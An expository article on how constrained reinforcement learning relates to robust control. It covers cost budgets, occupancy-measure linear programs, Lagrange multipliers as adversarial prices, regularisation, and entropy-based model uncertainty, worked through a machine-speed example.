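# How constrained reinforcement learning relates to robust control

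## Cost limits, worst cases and discounting: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and observing the rewards that follow. A designer can make such a program cautious in two ways. Constrained reinforcement learning sets an upper limit on some harm, such as collisions, and seeks the highest reward within that limit. Robust control allows for the model of the world being wrong, and seeks the behaviour with the best worst-case performance across a set of models. Both usually lower the average reward somewhat. Both problems can also be written mathematically as games against an opponent, and this similarity has led to differing accounts of how the two relate.

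### States, policies and discounted return

Both fields build on the Markov decision process (MDP), which has finite sets of states and actions. At each step the decision-maker observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state is s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is the Markov property. A starting distribution p₀ gives the probability of beginning in each state.

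A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the whole history of the run. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, though it may randomise there, for instance by taking one action with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, list several reasons for discounting. In economics γ reflects the interest rate, and in reliability engineering it describes a system with a geometric lifetime. The reliability reading is the most useful one here: discounting by γ is the same as adding rewards without any discount over a run that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. A factor of 0.95 then corresponds to an average run of 20 steps.

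Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because of the Bellman equation. Write v(s) for the best return obtainable from state s. Then

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ],

with the sum over next states s′. As Grand-Clément shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), this equation has exactly one solution, and taking a maximising action in every state gives a policy that is stationary, needs no randomisation and is optimal from every starting distribution at once. A budget on cost destroys the last two of these properties.

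### Adding a budget

A constrained MDP has a second quantity beside reward, a cost c(s, a), and a budget d. The task is to

maximise E[ Σ γ_r^t r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γ_c^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes the problem this way, with separate discount factors for reward (γ_r) and cost (γ_c), and describes it as one of the most popular formulations in the field. A policy is feasible if its average cost over runs stays within the budget, so individual runs of a feasible policy can still exceed it.

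As an example, an operator runs a machine and chooses its speed at each step. Running slowly earns a reward of 1 per step and never causes a failure. Running fast earns 2 per step, but the machine fails with probability p = 0.01 at each fast step. A failure incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run, though the operator still keeps the reward of 2 for that step. The reward discount factor γ_r is 0.95 and the budget d is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

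Let C be the expected discounted cost of always running fast. In the first step the machine fails with probability p, at a cost of 1. With probability 1 − p it survives, and the operator then faces the same situation one step later, which discounting multiplies by γ_c. Hence

C = p + (1 − p) γ_c C, which gives C = p/(1 − γ_c(1 − p)).

With γ_c = 0.9, the discounted cost of always running fast is 0.01/0.109, or 0.092, which is within the budget. With γ_c = 0.95, the same policy has a discounted cost of 0.168, which exceeds the budget. In the stopping-time interpretation, 0.092 is the probability that the machine fails before a clock stops, if the clock stops with probability 0.1 after each step. Without the clock, a machine that always runs fast is certain to fail eventually.

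By the same argument, always running fast earns a reward of 2/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99) = 33.6. Always running slow earns 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

### The occupancy measure and the linear program

Solving a constrained MDP by searching directly over policies is awkward. The probability of reaching a state at step 10 depends on a product of the choices at the nine steps before it, so the return is a complicated function of the policy. The standard way round this is to change variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is

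x(s, a) = Σ γ^t × (probability that s_t = s and a_t = a),

the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. (Some authors, including those of *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), multiply it by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to one.) The expected return is then the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in x.

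Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The numbers have to balance, in that the discounted time spent in a state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from everywhere else:

Σ x(s′, a) over a = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s, a) over s and a, for every state s′.

Grand-Clément proves that these equations, which are also linear, together with x ≥ 0 describe exactly the occupancy measures that policies can produce. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the same x can be used for both, and the constrained MDP becomes a linear program that maximises a linear reward subject to the balance equations, x ≥ 0 and a linear inequality for the budget. Standard software solves such programs efficiently. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions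 b.

The same formula shows why memory does not help here. Applying it to the occupancy measure of any policy, even one that depends on history, gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same return and cost. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies are also optimal for models with countably many states.

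For the machine with γ_r = γ_c = 0.95, the program has two unknowns, x_slow and x_fast. The balance equation is x_slow + x_fast = 1 + 0.95(x_slow + 0.99 x_fast), which simplifies to

0.05 x_slow + 0.0595 x_fast = 1.

The budget requires 0.01 x_fast ≤ 0.1, so x_fast is at most 10. Each extra unit of fast running displaces 1.19 units of slow running, for a net gain of 0.81 in reward, so the operator should run fast as much as the budget permits. The solution is x_fast = 10 and x_slow = 8.1, with a reward of 28.1. As a stationary policy, this means running fast with probability 10/18.1, about 0.55, at every step.

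| Policy | Discounted reward | Cost at γ_c = 0.95 | Cost at γ_c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast with probability 0.55 | 28.1 | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| Always fast | 33.6 | 0.168 | 0.092 |

### Why the best policy randomises and depends on the start

At γ_c = 0.95 the machine's only feasible stationary policy that does not randomise is to run slow for ever, which earns 20, against 28.1 for the randomised policy. The set of occupancy measures is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the policies that do not randomise. A linear objective always has a maximum at some corner, so ordinary MDPs need no randomisation. The budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners along its edges. Each new corner is a mixture of two old ones, so reaching the maximum may require randomisation.

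Randomisation can be hard to defend in practice. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, mentions the problem of accountability when chance decides what a customer sees or how a car drives. But the post also proves that even checking whether some non-randomised policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method for it is known.

The optimal policy also depends on where runs begin. The post's example has a left and a right state, and only the first step counts. In the left state, the decision-maker can stay, which adds nothing to the reward or to a second score, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from the second score. Being in the right state adds 1 to both. The second score must average at least zero. If half of all runs begin on the left, the best policy is to always move from the left state. If three quarters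 do, the best policy is to stay there with probability 2/3, which gives an average reward of 0.5, twice that of the best policy without randomisation. If all runs begin on the left, the policy can never move.

The same thing happens with the machine. Suppose it is already broken at the start of half of all runs, and those runs produce no reward and no cost. At γ_c = 0.95, the average cost of always running fast then falls from 0.168 to 0.084, which is within the budget. The operator of a working machine should now run fast at every step instead of at 55 per cent of them, even though the working machine has not changed. This is because the budget limits the average cost over all runs, and the runs that start broken use none of it.

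An operator who does not know the starting distribution therefore cannot solve the problem just once. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, derive bounds on how much the optimal reward can change with the starting distribution. Their best bound reuses the solution of the dual linear program, the companion problem that assigns a value to each state and each unit of budget. Because the starting distribution appears only in the dual program's objective, an old solution still satisfies the constraints and gives a valid upper bound for any new starting distribution. For the half-broken machines, the bound is 18.1 and the true optimum is 16.8.

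### When the two discount factors differ

The linear program requires reward and cost to share one discount factor. With γ_r = 0.95 and γ_c = 0.9, they have separate occupancy measures, and linear equations cannot ensure that both come from the same policy. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if a feasible policy exists, some optimal policy randomises only during an initial period and then follows a stationary rule. This policy depends on time as well as state, and the number of extra actions it needs for randomising is at most the number of constraints.

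*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that, for a sum of rewards with different discount factors, even a nearly optimal stationary policy may not exist. The common practice of subtracting the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward produces such a sum when the two have different discount factors. With many constraints, even checking feasibility can be hard. The 2020 post cites a theorem of Eugene Feinberg that this is NP-hard for m states and 2m − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors. The case of one reward and one cost is easier, and *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for it.

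### Planning for the worst model

Everything so far takes the transition probabilities as known. In practice a designer estimates them from data, or guesses. The single model that results is the nominal model; for the machine it is the statement that p = 0.01. Robust control replaces it with an uncertainty set U, for example all models whose probabilities lie within some margin of the estimates. The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest expected return over the models in U, and a robust MDP asks for the policy whose worst-case value is highest:

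maximise over policies π [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ],

where R(π, P) is the discounted return of π under the model P. It is customary to describe the inner minimum as the move of an opponent, "nature", that sees the policy and then picks the most damaging model. The guarantee carries over to statistics. If the data-gathering procedure yields a set that contains the true model with probability 0.95, then the robust policy achieves its worst-case value in reality with at least that probability.

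For an arbitrary set U the problem is intractable. Grand-Clément gives a proof that even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The usual remedy is an assumption called rectangularity, under which nature chooses separately at each state and action: U is a product of smaller sets U(s, a), and a bad choice for one pair puts no restriction on the choice for another. The Bellman equation then survives with a minimum inside it,

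v(s) = max over a of min over q in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ q(s′) v(s′) ],

where q stands for the probabilities of the next state. Starting from any guess for v and applying the right-hand side repeatedly shrinks the error by a factor of γ each time. The resulting policy is stationary, does not randomise and is optimal from every start. A weaker form of rectangularity lets nature choose separately at each state but jointly for all the actions there. Stationary policies still suffice if the set is also compact and convex, though they may have to randomise.

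Without rectangularity, there may be no policy that is optimal from every starting state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown probability governs the transitions out of two different states, and a high value is worst in one state while a low value is worst in the other. The overall worst case depends on both states, so the best action in one depends on how likely the run was to begin in the other. The shared parameter links the states much as a shared budget does in a constrained MDP. Grand-Clément also proves a converse, that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the convex hull of U is rectangular.

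Suppose the machine's failure probability can be anything up to a maximum p̄. The worst case for running fast is p̄, and always running fast is then worth 2/(0.05 + 0.95 p̄). This exceeds 20, the value of running slow, as long as p̄ is below 1/19, or about 0.053. The robust operator therefore runs fast at every step if p̄ is below that threshold and slow at every step if p̄ is above it, never mixing the two. An operator who allows for p̄ = 0.05 always runs fast, and so exceeds the budget of 0.1 at γ_c = 0.95 even if the nominal model is correct. The worst case here is defined by reward alone, so a failure counts only through the reward that the broken machine no longer earns.

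### Conservatism

Conservatism is the amount of reward a policy gives up, or the number of risky actions it avoids, to satisfy its safety requirement. At γ_c = 0.95, the budget lowers the machine operator's reward by 5.5, from 33.6 to 28.1, and removes 45 per cent of the fast steps. Always running slow lowers the reward by 13.6.

Robust methods are known for being too cautious. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not respond to the drone's policy, so planning as if it did may be "overly conservative". The paper also shows that worst-case value can fail to distinguish better policies from inferior ones. In its two-state example, one action reaches a rewarding state with twice the probability of the other, but the uncertainty set includes a model in which both probabilities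 are zero. Every policy therefore has the same worst-case value, including those that choose the inferior action for no gain in safety.

### Four views of the relation

On one view, a cost limit already guards against an adversary. The Lagrange multiplier that enforces the limit acts as the adversary's move, and a policy that withstands it is robust in some definite sense. A second view treats robust control as a constrained problem. Maximising the worst-case return over the models in U is the same as maximising a number z subject to the constraint, for each model in U, that the return under that model is at least z.

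Others hold that the two methods protect against different problems. A budget limits harm under a model the designer trusts, while an uncertainty set allows for errors in that model. With γ_c = 0.9, always running the machine fast has a discounted cost of 0.092 if p is 0.01 but 0.169 if p is really 0.02, so a small error in p can make a policy that seemed feasible exceed its budget. They therefore combine the methods in a robust constrained MDP, which evaluates the constraint, and often the objective too, under the worst model in the set.

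Under the last view, every run must be safe, and safety on average is not enough. Wachi and colleagues list several constraints of this kind, which must hold with probability one over a whole run or at each step. If the machine may never fail, the operator can never run it fast, even if a limit on expected cost would have allowed it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a single fixed penalty can replace a constraint when the best policy has to randomise, and about how the constraint's discount factor affects caution. Lowering that factor from 0.95 to 0.9 is enough to make always running fast acceptable. A budget of zero forces the machine to run slow, as does an uncertainty set that includes certain failure when running fast. At moderate settings, the budget produces a mixture of speeds, while the worst case produces a switch from one speed to the other.

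## The view that a cost limit already guards against an adversary

A constrained MDP is equivalent to a game against an opponent who sets prices. Let R(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, and C(π) its expected discounted cost. The constrained problem is then

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [ R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) ].

The operator chooses a policy π. The opponent sees it and chooses the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which is the penalty for each unit of cost above the budget d. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can raise λ without limit, and the score falls to minus infinity. If the policy's cost C(π) is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the operator with the reward R(π). The operator therefore does best by choosing the feasible policy with the highest reward, as in the original problem.

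The strongest argument that a cost limit protects against an adversary is that a constrained MDP is exactly equivalent to a robust MDP with known transitions and an uncertain reward.

### The budget as an uncertain reward

Robust MDPs usually have a bounded uncertainty set, so suppose that λ cannot exceed a cap Λ. The term λd is the same as a refund of λ(1 − γ)d at every step for ever, because the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). The score in the game is therefore the ordinary discounted return for the reward

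r − λc + λ(1 − γ)d.

As λ goes from 0 to Λ, this formula produces a family of rewards. The operator wants the policy with the highest worst-case return over this family, so the problem is a robust MDP.

The equivalence fails without the refund. If the reward were only r − λc, the opponent would always choose the largest λ, and the problem would become an ordinary MDP with a fixed penalty. With the refund, a large λ benefits a policy whose cost is below the limit, so the opponent's best choice depends on the policy.

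For the machine with both discount factors at 0.95 and a budget of 0.1, the refund is 0.005λ per step and continues after a failure. Each discounted step of fast running adds a net 0.81 to the reward and 0.01 to the cost. A policy with cost C therefore earns 20 + 81C, and its score in the game is

20 + 81C − λ(C − 0.1).

The table gives the scores for a cap of 200.

| Policy | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 81 | Score at λ = 200 | Worst score |
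|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 20.0 | 28.1 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Fast with probability 0.55 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Always fast | 33.6 | 28.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The mixed policy uses exactly its budget, so its score is the same whatever the penalty per failure. The robust problem and the constrained problem therefore have the same solution, and the policy is robust in that it guarantees a score of 28.1 for any penalty up to the cap.

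The cap on λ has to be above 81. With a cap of 50, always running fast scores 30.2 at worst, so the operator would choose it and exceed the budget. A safe cap can be calculated in advance. Running slow uses none of the budget and scores 20 + 0.1λ, while no policy earns more than 33.6. The opponent's best λ is therefore at most 136, and any cap above that is safe.

### One price for the whole run

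This uncertainty set is not rectangular, since the same λ applies to every state and step of the run. That is much less of a problem when the rewards are uncertain than when the transitions are, because the return is linear in the reward.

Grand-Clément concludes from this linearity that some stationary policy is optimal if the set of possible rewards is closed and bounded, and that if the set is also convex, the operator gains nothing by seeing the reward before choosing a policy. When the set consists of finitely many rewards, or of all mixtures of them, the robust problem is a linear program. For the budget, only the rewards with λ = 0 and λ = Λ need to be considered, because a quantity that is linear in λ reaches its minimum at one of the two ends.

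The usual robust Bellman equation, however, gives the wrong answer. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that this equation solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the true one. In the machine example, that set allows one price while the machine works and another after it has failed. Nature then sets the price to zero after a failure, which cancels the refund there. This replaces the budget for the whole run with a separate limit at each state. To be safe against any price while the machine works, the operator must keep the expected cost of each step to 0.005, and so runs fast at only half the steps. The reward falls from 28.1 to 27.4, and 9 per cent of the budget is left unspent. If nature can also set different prices for fast and slow steps, the operator never runs fast and earns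 20.

Gadot and colleagues also measured this effect. They trained one policy against a rectangular set of rewards and another against a coupled set, in which a single limit applies to all the changes in reward together. They tested both on 1,000 rewards drawn from a distribution that neither was trained on. The policy trained against the coupled set did better in the worst 5 per cent of cases and was less sensitive to a badly chosen set size.

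Uncertain rewards also lead to randomised policies. Grand-Clément's simplest example has one state and two actions, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the best policy chooses between them by a fair coin toss each time. Policies in this model cannot depend on the rewards received. If they could, the decision-maker could try an action once, see whether it gives the reward, and then stick with the better one. This would work against the two original rewards, but it would fail if nature could also choose any mixture of them. The machine's prices form such a convex set, so nature can pick λ = 81, where every policy scores 28.1 and observing the price does not help.

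### Why the right price does not give the right policy

Fixing the opponent's penalty at its best value, 81, and solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − 81c will not recover the 55 per cent mixture of running slow and running fast. At that penalty, running slow, running fast and every mixture of the two are equally good. A standard solver will return one of the two policies that do not randomise, which either uses none of the budget or exceeds it. At a penalty of 80 the only optimal policy is always fast, and at 82 it is always slow, so no fixed penalty makes the mixture the unique best policy.

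The operator also cannot work out the mixture from the Lagrange multiplier. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the multiplier would still be 81, but the best policy would run fast at only 26 per cent of steps.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes this objection in general form. The reward hypothesis, due to the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, is that a single reward signal can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. The post shows that optimal multipliers cannot merge reward and cost into one reward on the same states and actions, because only the constrained problem can require randomisation. Multipliers therefore do not bring constrained problems under the hypothesis. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, always playing rock has the same expected winnings as any other strategy,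 but it will lose once the opponent adapts.

This counts against replacing a constraint with a fixed penalty, but it leaves the adversarial reading intact. The mixture is the best policy only because the opponent can still change the price. (Whether a single price is enough in other respects, including whether there is a duality gap, is a separate question.)

The same point matters for learning algorithms, which often adjust the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, raising the multiplier when the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowering it otherwise. The post argues that the multiplier should change much faster than the policy, so that the policy always faces something close to the opponent's best reply. It tests this on a problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy takes each action half the time. With a fast multiplier, the policy settles at one half, slowly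 and with oscillations. With a slow multiplier, it keeps swinging between the two extremes. According to the post, nearly all papers on constrained learning that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one.

### The case for constraints as a standard

Fixed penalties also have practical drawbacks. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm. Achiam starts from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. A designer who uses a penalty instead has to guess its size, because nothing that can be checked before training links a penalty to a level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the learner behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing.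 Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the learner safe during training.

Achiam also argues that safety requirements have a natural saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further brings no useful gain in safety. A budget has such a point, unlike a plain penalty. Achiam rejects methods based only on a single return, such as limiting its variance or keeping it above a minimum, because they conflate task performance with safety. The same criticism applies to the robust operator of the previous section, for whom a failure mattered only through lost reward. Another alternative is to treat a policy as safe if every mistake can be undone, but this rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

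One objection is that a badly written cost function can be as dangerous as a badly written reward, so the designer still has to specify correctly what counts as harm. Achiam replies that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and conjectures that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for another. The thesis does not test this conjecture.

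Specifying a constraint does not make training safe either. Achiam notes that the constrained MDP framework does not by itself provide a way to satisfy the constraint during learning, and recommends judging algorithms by their average cost over all of training. In the thesis's experiments on simulated robots, costs and returns oscillate under the standard update of the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost. Making the multiplier respond to the current excess cost as well as the accumulated excess damps the oscillations.

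### Regularisation as protection against uncertain rewards

Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract a regulariser from the reward, a function of the policy that is usually there to stabilise learning or encourage exploration. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst reward in a set. Suppose that the transitions are known and that the rewards at each state s can differ from their nominal values by any vector in a set R_s, chosen separately for each state. The worst-case value of a policy π is then the largest v that satisfies

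v(s) ≤ (nominal Bellman update of v at s) − Ω_s(π), where Ω_s(π) = max over u in R_s of [ −Σ π(a|s) u(a) ].

The regulariser Ω_s(π) is the largest expected loss that nature can cause by changing the rewards at s. If R_s is a ball of radius α, the loss is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that chooses evenly between two actions, so this kind of uncertainty favours randomising.

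The theorem also covers the entropy bonus, the most common regulariser, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable. The corresponding set contains only increases in reward, of at least ln(1/π(a|s)) for action a in state s, and it depends on the policy itself. Such a set is hard to interpret as a designer's uncertainty about the world, so the robust reading is more convincing for balls than for entropy.

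For coupled rewards, Gadot and colleagues derive a regulariser that depends on the occupancy measure. If the whole table of rewards can move by a distance α from its nominal values, the worst-case return is the nominal return minus α times the length of the occupancy vector. An adversary does the most damage by cutting rewards where the policy spends most of its time, so the best defence is to spread visits over many states and actions.

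A budget fits the same pattern. Taking the minimum over prices from 0 to Λ leaves

R(π) − Λ max(0, C(π) − d).

The regulariser is zero up to the budget and rises by Λ for each unit of cost beyond it. At a cap of 200, this expression has a unique maximum at the 55 per cent mixture. No fixed penalty per unit of cost could make that mixture the unique maximum, because this requires the kink at the budget. No per-step reward can reproduce the kink, because it depends on the expected total cost.

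### Entropy and constraints together

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) report in *Viability of Future Actions* that an entropy bonus combined with constraints helps when the dynamics change. A bonus that protected only against changes in reward should be of little help in that case. They study systems that must never enter a set of failure states, and add to the return the policy's discounted entropy multiplied by a temperature α.

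Their explanation is that constraints limit entropy. In a state with n safe actions, a safe policy has an entropy of at most ln n. On a grid with four moves, this limit is 1.39 in the open but 1.10 beside a cliff, where one move is forbidden. A policy rewarded for entropy over the whole run therefore tends to avoid the edge and keep more safe actions for later. In their grid example, raising the temperature moved the most likely path further from the cliff and made it longer.

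They also prove that a penalty can replace the constraint. For any temperature above zero, a large enough penalty brings the policy as close as desired to the constrained one. The match is never exact, since an entropy-regularised policy gives every action some probability. But once the penalty passes a finite threshold, the policy that always takes the most likely action is safe. This does not contradict the machine example, where fixed penalties did not work, because a ban on failure corresponds to a budget of zero. With that budget, any penalty above 81 also gives the right policy, which is to run slow.

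In the main tests, they trained policies without noise on two simulated systems, a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. They then added random noise to the policy's most likely action at each step and counted how often the system avoided failure over 100 episodes for each temperature. The pendulum started upright and had to stay within 90 degrees of vertical, but the reward favoured an angle of 40 degrees, which its motor was too weak to hold. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and tolerated stronger noise on both systems.

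With this protection, the hopper moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some training runs produced a robot that stood still. The evidence is also limited to noise in the actions. Massiani and colleagues prove that a higher temperature increases the discounted entropy of the constrained policy, but they show the link from entropy to noise tolerance only empirically. Their work is the best support here for the idea that a constrained learner gains some protection against changed dynamics, though the protection comes from the entropy bonus and the constraint together.

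### Protection against an unknown penalty

A cost limit requires the designer to know what the harm is, even if they are unsure how heavily to weigh it against reward. Quantilal control relaxes this requirement. The designer starts from a trusted policy, such as the way experienced staff run the machine, and supposes that the stated reward leaves out some penalty. The designer assumes only that the penalty is never negative and that its expected discounted total under the trusted policy is at most 1. A quantilal policy maximises reward minus η times the penalty, for the worst penalty that meets these conditions, where the designer chooses the weight η.

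The opponent does the most damage by placing the whole penalty on the state that the new policy visits most often relative to the trusted one. The loss is η times the largest ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the trusted policy's. If the new policy enters a state that the trusted policy never visits, the ratio and the possible loss are both infinite. The designer can also limit the ratio directly, which gives nearly the same policies. If the ratio never exceeds 2, no hidden penalty can reduce the new policy's return by more than twice as much as it reduces the trusted policy's.

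Suppose that experienced staff run the machine fast at 20 per cent of steps, and that the penalty depends on both speed and state. Their discounted number of fast steps is 3.9. A limit of 2 allows 7.7, so the machine runs fast at about 42 per cent of steps and the reward rises from 23.1 to 26.2. The operator does not need to know whether the hidden harm is wear, noise or something else.

As in a constrained MDP, the best policy can be stationary but may have to randomise, and linear programming can find it efficiently. The strength of the guarantee depends on how good the trusted policy is. If the staff already do serious harm, a limit of 2 allows up to twice that harm.

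### Prices change, but the dynamics do not

In all these equivalences the opponent changes rewards, prices or penalties, while the transitions stay as the nominal model has them. Derman and colleagues show what happens when the transitions are uncertain too. If they can move within a ball of radius β at each state, the regulariser gains a further term,

β γ × (length of the value vector v) × (length of the action probabilities).

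The size of the penalty now depends on v, the values being calculated. A wrong transition does more harm when more future reward is at stake, so no penalty fixed in advance can represent that harm. The method is still much faster than standard robust evaluation. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the regulariser, compared with 54.8 seconds for the standard method. But the proof that it converges requires β to shrink towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

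For the machine, the mixed policy scores 28.1 at every price because its cost under the nominal model equals the budget. If the failure probability is really 0.02 instead of 0.01, the same policy has a cost of 0.183 and a reward of 25.7. No price that the opponent in the price game could choose would have revealed this to the operator, because the policy does not exceed the budget under the nominal model.

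## The view that robust control is itself a constrained problem

Robust control has to limit how far nature can change the model. If nature could replace the nominal model with any other, it would make every risky action fail, and a robust policy could take no risks. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, with several co-authors, express the limit as a budget for distorting the model. For a fixed policy, nature then faces its own constrained MDP. At each step it chooses the probabilities of the next state to lower the operator's return while keeping the total distortion within the budget.

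### Relative entropy

The budget limits relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the nominal model gives outcome i the probability p_i and nature changes this to q_i, the relative entropy is

Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i),

with natural logarithms. It is zero if nature changes nothing. It is infinite if nature gives any probability to an outcome that the nominal model rules out, so nature can make fast running more dangerous but cannot make a slow machine fail. On a fast step, raising the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02 uses 0.004 of entropy, raising it to 0.05 uses 0.041, and making failure certain uses 4.6.

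Relative entropy also measures how easy it is to distinguish two models using data. If the distorted model is the true one, relative entropy is the average gain in log-likelihood per observation from using it instead of the nominal model. A change from 0.01 to 0.027 has a relative entropy of 0.0097, so the operator would need records of about 300 fast steps before the likelihood ratio typically reached 20 to 1 in favour of the true model. An operator with fewer records has good reason to guard against that change.

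QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* describes a calibration of this kind for US consumption growth from 1948 to 2006. The worst-case model has a detection error probability of 0.05, meaning that a statistical test between it and the nominal model would pick the wrong one about 5 per cent of the time. It lowers average quarterly growth from 0.50 to 0.34 per cent and fits the historical data nearly as well as the nominal model.

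### A limit and a price

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, compare two problems. Let R(π, Q) be the expected return of policy π under nature's model Q, and let H be the total relative entropy over the run, discounted so that nature does not spend it all early. The constraint problem sets a limit η on entropy:

max over π, min over Q with H ≤ η, of R(π, Q).

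The multiplier problem removes the limit and charges nature θ for each unit of entropy:

max over π, min over Q, of [ R(π, Q) + θH ].

A low θ makes distortion cheap, so the operator has to be more cautious.

For a fixed policy, nature's problem is convex, so a suitable multiplier θ has the same effect as the limit η. The right θ maximises the score in the multiplier problem minus θη. The operator is also maximising, so the policy and θ can be chosen in either order. Hansen and colleagues use this to prove that for every limit η there is a θ at which the multiplier problem has the same solution as the problem with the limit.

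The multiplier θ works better than λ, which even at its best value could not separate the machine's feasible policies from those that exceeded the budget. At any θ, a policy's worst-case return under the limit is at least its multiplier score minus θη. Any policy with the best score at the right θ therefore guarantees the best possible worst-case return, so it also solves the constraint problem.

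### The exponential formula

The multiplier problem has a simple solution for a single step. Suppose that outcome i is worth V_i. Nature chooses the probabilities q_i to minimise

Σ q_i [ V_i + θ log(q_i/p_i) ],

subject to their adding up to one. At the minimum, the expression in brackets has the same value for every outcome, since otherwise nature could gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. This means that q_i is proportional to p_i exp(−V_i/θ). Dividing by the sum of these terms, E[exp(−V/θ)], makes the probabilities add up to one, and the common value of the bracket is then

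−θ log E[exp(−V/θ)],

where the expectation uses the nominal probabilities. This is the worst-case value, including the charge for entropy.

Suppose a failure has probability 0.01 and causes a loss L. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by exp(L/θ). When L/θ = 1, nature's probability of failure is 0.01 × 2.718/(0.99 + 0.01 × 2.718), or 0.027. When L/θ = 3, it is 0.17. For a given θ, the distortion grows with the loss, and a failure that caused no loss would keep its nominal odds.

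Control theorists knew the same formula as a description of risk aversion. A risk-sensitive decision-maker trusts the nominal model but dislikes variation in outcomes. If V is normally distributed, the formula equals the mean of V minus 1/(2θ) times its variance. According to Hansen and colleagues, David Jacobson in 1973 and Peter Whittle in 1981 first showed that solving a robust problem with a penalty gives the risk-sensitive rule. Hansen and Sargent later added discounting.

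An observer therefore cannot tell from the rule alone whether the decision-maker doubts the model or dislikes risk. Similarly, in a model of saving in QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, a concern for robustness has the same observable effects as greater patience. The robust rule does differ from the ordinary optimal rule, however. In linear systems with quadratic costs, only the robust rule depends on the size of the random shocks, as Hansen and Sargent (2004) show in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*.

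In an MDP, the formula replaces the ordinary average over next states:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − γθ log Σ P(s, a, s′) exp(−v(s′)/θ) ].

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) proves that the robust and risk-sensitive problems have the same values in this setting, and extends the result to a large class of risk measures, each with its own penalty on nature. An ordinary uncertainty set is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The optimal policy is stationary and can be deterministic. In the machine example, the operator following this policy runs fast at every step if θ is above 7.0 and slow at every step if it is below.

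### Why the preferences still differ

An entropy limit and its matching penalty lead to the same choice in one problem, but they can rank other options differently. The table compares an operator with an entropy limit of 0.0097 to one with a fixed penalty of θ = 10. Both face a loss with a nominal probability of 0.01, and the table shows how much each would pay to avoid the risk.

| Loss | Expected loss under the nominal model | Payment with a fixed limit | Payment with a fixed price |
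|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.75 |

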